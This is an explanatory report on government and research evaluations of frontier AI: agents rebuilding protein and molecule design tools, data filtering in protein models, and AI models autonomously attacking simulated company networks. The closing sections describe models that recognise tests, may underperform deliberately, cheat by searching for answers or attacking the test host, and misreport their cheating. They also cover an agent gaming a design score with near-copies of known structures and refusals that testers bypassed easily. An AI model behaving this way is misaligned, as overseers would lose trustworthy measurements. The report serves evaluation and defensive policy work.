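| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 100.5 | 99.9 | 54.7 |

When the researchers ran ProteinMPNN's own training code within the same limits as the agents, it reached 89 per cent of the original tool's performance. Three of the four agents averaged higher than that when they had the paper. This does not mean that they built better tools, because they knew which measure counted and worked to raise it, while the original developers had wider aims.

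GPT-5.6 Sol scored as high as 105.3 on RFdiffusion3 with a program that looked up known protein structures and returned near copies of them rather than designing new ones. A tester who saw only the scores would have taken this for the best result in the study. Claude's two best attempts were real models, but almost none of their designs contained a sheet, one of the main structural elements of natural proteins, compared with 98 of 100 designs from the original tool.

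The agents may also have memorised some of the answers. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and its code was probably in the models' training data. An AI judge found signs of memorised details in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 attempts to rebuild the closed tool. Little of the agents' code matched the published code exactly, so they did not simply copy it, but it is not known how much memorisation helped them.

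The closed tool is therefore the fairest test of whether secrecy works, but it was also the easiest. A panel of AI models rated its complexity at 25.7 out of 100, compared with 72.9 for RFdiffusion3. The agents had to rebuild only its basic generator, without the parts that improve a molecule or predict whether chemists could make it. The score compared the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules with the original tool's share. Since the original's share was 97.5 per cent, even a version that produced only valid molecules could score no more than 102.6.

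### What this means for secrecy

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over what a tool can do. The evidence supports this for simple functions. An attempt cost an average of $12.73 for the closed tool and $19.22 for ProteinMPNN, including computing time, so someone could try many times and keep the best result.

The researchers also advise developers to be more careful about what they publish, but their results suggest that leaving out detail would achieve little. Giving agents the full paper describing the tool raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5 to 92.2. It made almost no difference for the closed tool, where scores were already close to the maximum. Leaving out detail may have a larger effect for a truly new tool, because agents could not rely on remembering its paper.

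The researchers suggest controls on data as another protection. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every agent received data. For the closed tool, the researchers did not have the exact set of molecules its makers had used, so they supplied about a million similar ones, which were good enough for the basic generator. Whether an outsider could find an adequate substitute for scarce data on pathogens is a more important and much harder question.

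### Removing dangerous data from open models

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data of models they release openly. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. AISI helped to test this kind of protection in a companion study of protein language models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They used the design of ESM-2, the family that developers most often adapt, according to Epoch AI.

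Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better, but filtering reduced this gain mainly for viral proteins. On those proteins, filtered models gained only about 36 per cent as much from the increase in size as unfiltered models did (95 per cent interval 13 to 60 per cent), compared with 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Filtering was therefore most useful in the largest models, which would otherwise have learned the most about viruses.

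The researchers also compared narrow filtering, which removes only proteins from viruses that infect humans, with broad filtering, which removes all viral proteins and their close relatives. Broad filtering removed 42 times as many entries, but in a mid-sized model its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Broad filtering still has a drawback, since vaccine researchers also want models that work well on viruses.

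Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the performance lost to filtering, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger ones. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. They did not release their models, their filtered data or the code that undid the filtering.

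The study gives better support for data controls than *ReproBAIT* does. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families, which suggests they could not easily infer the missing information from other data. However, the researchers trained each model only once and used a single design. ESM-2 models are also relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, so a stronger kind of model might behave differently.

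### Choosing and running a tool

An agent does not need to rebuild a tool if it can find and run a suitable one. In the RAND study, Lee and colleagues first asked seven agents to name the right tool for a task. Six scored above 80 per cent when matching a function to one of 53 tools. Many scored between about 30 and 70 per cent when the questions described a particular design goal with some potential for harm. The scores were lower partly because agents refused some questions, but they also did worse on the questions they answered.

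The agents then tried to operate two tools, with ten attempts at each version of a task. One task was to repeat a calculation from the paper on EVEscape, which predicts how mutations help viruses escape immunity. The other was to redesign a protein with ESM3. Most agents that attempted the tasks could do them, but not every time. Failures often came from one small mistake in handling the data. Lee and colleagues think a person checking the agent's work could probably prevent many of these failures, even without knowing the tool beforehand.

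Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly refused the tasks that involved viral proteins or were stopped by their developers' filters. The open-weight models attempted those tasks, and they performed about as well as the best closed models on a harmless protein that glows green. That task was too simple to show whether the models differ in more advanced design work. Still, a refusal by one company's model protects little if the user can switch to another model that is good enough.

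### From working software to harm

Using a tool, rebuilding it and causing harm with it are different achievements. The published studies cover only the first two, and nobody in them made anything physical.

RAND measured the outcome furthest from actual harm. The researchers scored whether an agent followed a workable procedure, and did not check whether its designs would function. They note that finding the promising designs from such tools takes computer filtering and laboratory screening. The study is good evidence that an agent can help someone get started with a tool, which is at most one step towards harm.

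*ReproBAIT* comes a little closer, because scientists have made proteins designed by the original ProteinMPNN, and 76 to 88 per cent of those they tested folded correctly. An agent's copy with the same accuracy score might do as well, but nobody has made proteins designed by one. A protein that folds correctly is also not necessarily dangerous. The evidence for the closed tool is weaker still, since a chemically valid molecule may have no effect on the body.

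The filtering study measured how well models predict viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, no benchmark yet connects these scores to biological risk. Officials can therefore say that filtering removed a capability and that it came back, but not how much either change affected the risk.

Rebuilding a tool helps an attacker only if lack of access to it was what stopped them. New experimental data raise a tool's risk level in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, and an outsider usually lacks such data. *ReproBAIT* therefore provides the least evidence about the tools that most need protection. An attacker with a perfect copy would still have to complete the physical steps of the risk chain.

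The studies could also understate what agents make possible. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several tools in one project, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation, but RAND tested two tools separately and AISI's agents rebuilt one at a time. Muthupandiyan and colleagues add that the skills needed to rebuild a tool are also useful for inventing one, though they did not test this.

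None of the studies compared agents with people working without AI, so they measured capability rather than uplift. Skilled people could already build such tools. GovAI gives the example of Boltz-1, an open model built by three MIT graduate students in four months that matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. For people like them, an agent that rebuilds a simpler tool in half a day mostly saves time. It could make a much bigger difference to someone who cannot program. But that person would have to find the data and judge whether the copy worked, both of which the researchers did in *ReproBAIT*.

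## Testing whether models can attack computer networks

In April 2026, an AI model took over one of AISI's simulated company networks for the first time. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better defended one in every run they completed.

### Puzzles and ranges

AISI uses two main kinds of test. The cheaper to run is the capture-the-flag challenge, a short security puzzle in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 puzzles, at four levels of difficulty, that AISI uses to compare models over time.

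| Level | Who could usually solve it | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than ten years | 8 |

No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the expert level has the fewest puzzles, so one or two can change a model's score noticeably.

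A puzzle tests one skill at a time, and its designer has made sure a solution exists. A real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or weeks, remember what has already worked and find another way when something fails. A cyber range tests these abilities together. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said the limits of puzzles had partly inspired the move to ranges.

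Simple arithmetic shows how much the combination matters. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times, or about 19 per cent. If the chance at each step rises to 99 per cent, the chance for the whole attack rises to about 72 per cent. An improvement that would hardly show on a set of puzzles nearly quadruples the number of completed attacks. (The percentages are invented, and a real agent can often retry a failed step.)

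Ranges take a long time to build, so AISI has few of them, and it usually runs each model only ten times. It therefore treats range results as weaker evidence than puzzle results when comparing models. The puzzles are better for measuring a trend, though range results give a better idea of what an attacker could do.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that testers group the steps into nine milestones and score a model by how far it gets. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*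 reports AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which completed either attack.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

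OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By then Anthropic had given AISI a later version of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show exactly how much better the later version was.

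The later version was still called Mythos Preview, and an official who knew only the April result would have underestimated it a month later. Agreements that let a government test a model only once, before release, can therefore leave the government with an outdated result, so access to later versions is worth negotiating for.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, at least once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The Last Ones had no defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. This makes the range easier to attack than a bank's network, but perhaps not much easier than the network of a small business where nobody watches for intruders.

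### How long a task a model can complete

AISI also converts its puzzle results into a time horizon, a measure of the length of task a model can complete. To work out how long a human expert would take on each puzzle, AISI timed people on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then runs the models and calculates the task length, measured by the expert's time rather than the model's, at which each model would succeed in 80 per cent of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would probably solve four out of five puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled AISI's.

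In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length for the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Task length grows 2.8 times in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach about 45 minutes after one year and 2 hours after two at the slower rate, compared with about 94 minutes and 9 hours at the faster rate.

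Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a steeper trend, partly because its puzzles had become too easy to measure the models' abilities. The longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. They did so even though AISI limits computation in these tests to keep the results comparable.

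The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of models on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models separately with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50 per cent success rate, so its task lengths are not comparable with AISI's, but both organisations found that progress had sped up.

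The measure is useful for planning because it shows how quickly a test or defence may become outdated. It is less useful for predicting attacks because the puzzles cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, and a model may fail at something a person does quickly.

### Zero Energy

By July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, so that range no longer showed much about what the best models could do. AISI had been building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have doubled before the range was ready.

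Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and experts reviewed its security design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), it differs from The Last Ones mainly in having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

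Leaving out the planted route makes success more impressive. In The Last Ones, a model had to find a series of planted weaknesses, while in Zero Energy it had to find weaknesses that the designers had not intended and that expert reviewers had presumably missed. But if every model had failed Zero Energy, AISI could not have known whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no way in.

AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. The table shows these results alongside those from the earlier ranges, including one for the open-weight model Kimi K3.

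| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
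| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault in the computer infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) also reports. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions. Still, the difference between no successes and an unbroken series of them is too large to be luck. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, also found GPT-6 Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

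The two Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research". Earlier models had succeeded by applying known techniques, which defenders can prepare for more easily.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper to run, with a median cost of about $168 per completed run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The title of Constantin's (2026) report, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to this run, not a typical one. As Thesis9 points out, some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. A fairer comparison would be with the time human experts take to attack Zero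 Energy.

### What the range leaves out

The most important omission from Zero Energy is an active defender. The range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding. AISI had said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Without such ranges, it could not learn whether the Astra models would avoid detection, keep their access after someone noticed them or do real damage. This omission matters more for Zero Energy than it did for The Last Ones, because a company that has invested in a well-protected network is more likely than a small business to have people watching it.

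A setup mistake also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started from a position that an attacker would first have to reach. The mistake probably does not explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed. But the test does not show whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

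Other differences made the range easier to attack in some ways and harder in others. It was smaller than most company networks, so it was quicker to search but offered fewer ways in. It had no cloud systems and no real users, whose mistakes attackers often depend on. The models also had no internet access, which an ordinary attacker would have, though withholding it was a sensible precaution after the incident of July 2026.

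The test also did not measure how hard it would be to get past the model's safeguards, because they were off. OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work. OpenAI keeps a more permissive version for approved security professionals and monitors how they use it, so an attacker might try to pose as one of them.

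### What AISI and the NCSC concluded

AISI concluded that the models could break into a more secure network without human help and by routes that nobody had planted. It saw this as a rapid advance since April, though it could not measure how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones. It also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that succeeds every time may be capable of much more than the test required. This is right about the models' skill in networks of this kind, but they might do worse against a company with an alert security team.

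AISI's results supported OpenAI's own rating of both its GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework it uses to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities. One of the criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from beginning to end, when given only a general goal. Zero Energy directly tests most of this, but it gives models a head start, so it doesn't quite test an attack from beginning to end. A company might exaggerate its product's abilities for publicity, so an official has more reason to act on the rating after the government has checked it.

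The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes progress in frontier models as changing every organisation's risk calculation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and repair flaws faster. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that the NCSC thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. None of the advice was new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to follow it sooner.

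That response is proportionate. Organisations would benefit from these measures even if active defenders could have stopped both Astra models, so they do not need to wait for tests on a more realistic range. The advice also fits what the NCSC sees in real attacks. By November, it had observed a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without AI. AI mainly made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

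Zero Energy therefore seems to be ahead of what most criminals do. The strongest models have safeguards and cost more. The NCSC attributed much of the rise to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. How soon ordinary attackers can do what the Astra models did depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

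Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can undo the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Testing such a model therefore shows what anyone with suitable computers may be able to do with it after release.

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking. It tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's.

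AISI estimated that the newer open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the ranges it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the puzzles. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was released.

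AISI considers the puzzle result more reliable because it is based on many more tasks. But the range tests skills closer to those an attacker needs, so seven months may be the better estimate of the practical lag. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to pursue a long plan. If the problem was pursuing a long plan, general improvements in AI agents could close the gap without any specific effort to improve the models' hacking skills.

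The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run on The Last Ones with the full computation allowance cost about $85 for either Claude model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts don't help with a step that DeepSeek can never complete, but for easier attacks they may make a cheap model more useful than an expensive one that usually succeeds, even if most of the cheap model's attempts fail.

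Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a puzzle, but AISI easily got past the refusals. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The estimate of the lag comes from comparisons with closed models released up to February 2026, before the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that the estimate does not show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

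### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its average was slightly better than the 16 steps AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, so the lag on this measure was still within AISI's range of four to seven months.

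The lag was shorter when measured by first completion. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the weights of another model that could complete The Last Ones were due to be released less than four months later. Even the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times as often as that model, but a defender may care more about when an attack becomes possible for everyone than about when it becomes reliable.

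The other main test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On its own, the 32 per cent score makes Kimi K3 look closer to the best models than it was, because it includes credit for early progress that would not by itself give an attacker control.

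AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. That estimate was therefore less certain than those for the other models.

Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The American models' safeguards were switched off for the test but are on in public use. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it overstates the advantage an ordinary attacker would get from choosing an American model.

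Anyone could already use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service when the assessment came out, four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. In principle, this was the last chance for a test to influence the release, which nobody could reverse. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Neither government had the power to stop the release, so the assessment was mainly useful to defenders.

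### Advance notice for defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. When a government test shows that a closed model can do something dangerous, defenders can expect an open-weight model to do it some months later, without the same safeguards. This early warning is one of the best practical reasons to test frontier models for hacking.

The notice is shorter than the lag, however, because testing and publishing take time. AISI was already publishing results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour by 28 September 2026. If an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra four to seven months after that date, it will do so between late January and late April 2027. But AISI did not publish the Zero Energy result until 1 December, which gave readers two to five months' notice, and perhaps less, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the September results. These dates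 are only an illustration, because AISI does not know whether the lag will hold for the newest models.

The interval also carries some danger. The NCSC has seen attackers use illegally resold access to closed models, and the safeguards on those models can fail. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can already attack weakly defended networks, so the advance notice applies mainly to attacks on better defended organisations, which may have assumed their defences were good enough.

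Software makers already appear to be using AI to find and repair flaws faster. In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a repair protects an organisation only after the organisation installs it, and it may show attackers where the flaw was. Organisations that install updates slowly could therefore be in more danger than before.

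## Judging whether a result is too low or too high

A published test result can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Most causes of error leave signs in the data or the description of the test, so an official without access to the model can often tell whether a result is likely to be too low or too high.

### What ten attempts can show

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the later one is better.

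A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a task. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, this would still happen about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). If its true rate were 31 per cent, it would happen about 2.5 per cent of the time, which is the usual cut-off for one end of the interval. Ten failures are therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 31 per cent, and an attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate than that.

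| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 2–40% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 76–100% |

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. They mainly warn about the most common formula for error bars, which works only for large samples. When a model passes or fails every time, that formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time in their simulations.

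The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap a lot, but two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. The later version may well still be better, since it also completed Cooling Tower.

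These intervals account only for chance variation within the test. Ten attempts on one simulated network are evidence about that network, but another might be much harder or easier. Sets of related questions have a similar problem, because a model that understands a passage of text will probably answer several questions about it correctly. Bowyer and colleagues found that treating such questions as independent makes the intervals too narrow. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running attempts on tasks where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which uses a limited budget better than giving every task the same number of attempts.

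### Limits on computation

Testers measure an agent's computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop an attempt when it reaches a set number. Until late 2025 this limit seldom mattered, because most models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models could solve about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

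Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. An official who had decided to act on any model that succeeded 20 per cent of the time would act on this one if it was tested at the higher limit, but not at the lower one.

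Low limits affect long tasks most, because the computation an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. On AISI's hacking puzzles, the time horizon of the best models was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had measured a doubling time of 4.7 months with the lower limit, and at that rate a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. The higher limit also made the recent trend about 60 per cent steeper, so 4.7 months probably understates the pace of progress.

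A reader can detect this error from a graph of success against tokens. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is a minimum. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* converts the gain from the last doubling of the limit into a gain per tenfold increase, and counts anything under one percentage point as nearly flat. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent at half the limit and 41.5 per cent at the full limit (invented figures). Dividing the 1.5-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives about 5 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising. All ten models that AISI tested on its puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

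A score may stop rising with extra computation because the model can do no better, or because it is already completing most of the test. On The Last Ones, the scores of two of the five models levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the end of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. Extra computation also helps less in some subjects. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit. AISI thinks computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Too little computation is therefore more likely to make scores too low on hacking tests than on written biology tests, although the study did not test dangerous biology.

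Generous test rules can make a result too high. In the same study, models could submit up to 999 answers to a question, and in half of the attempts on the non-hacking tests the software showed them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder usually knows whether an attack has worked. In biology, people may have to run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right, so a score with instant feedback would probably be too high.

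Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit on a single attempt. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are repeated many times. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. This figure is high when the limit is too low for attempts to succeed, falls as the limit increases, and rises again when the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a useful estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

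### Faulty software around the model

A low score may also come from the tools that connect a model to the test. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did, and found refusals and faulty use of tools as well as genuine failures. A report deserves suspicion if it gives only the average score and does not mention that anyone read the transcripts.

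The company that hosts a model can also cause problems, for example by running a compressed version that performs worse. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of government testing bodies, recommends first trying a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large unexplained shortfall suggests a fault in the set-up. The developer's score may be too high, but the tester should still find out why the two scores differ.

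### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by AISI staff, asked 12 models to judge which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. There were 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

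This measures what models can do when someone asks them directly. A model busy with a task may never consider whether it is in a test, but if it does, it may find plenty of clues. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who a human operator was, despite precautions.

A model that detects it is being tested could produce a result that is too high or too low. It might refuse more requests because it detects that its behaviour is being checked, or act recklessly because it treats the test as a simulation without consequences. A model could also deliberately underperform, so a low score does not by itself prove that it lacks the ability.

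The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that open-weight models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Most of this research concerns how safely models behave, so it is weak evidence about whether recognising a test distorts scores for hacking or biology skills.

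The visible sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its written reasoning about being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos made such remarks more often than its predecessors, according to The Information. However, NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This is probably the hardest error in this section to detect from a published report.

### Cheating

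An agent can also score high without doing what the test was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes beyond the scope of the task, even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer that runs the test instead of the intended target.

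Every model AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases. They also include attempts to cheat that failed, as many did. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated one.

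Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Faulty tests can produce false successes as well as false failures, because they can encourage cheating. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way around it.

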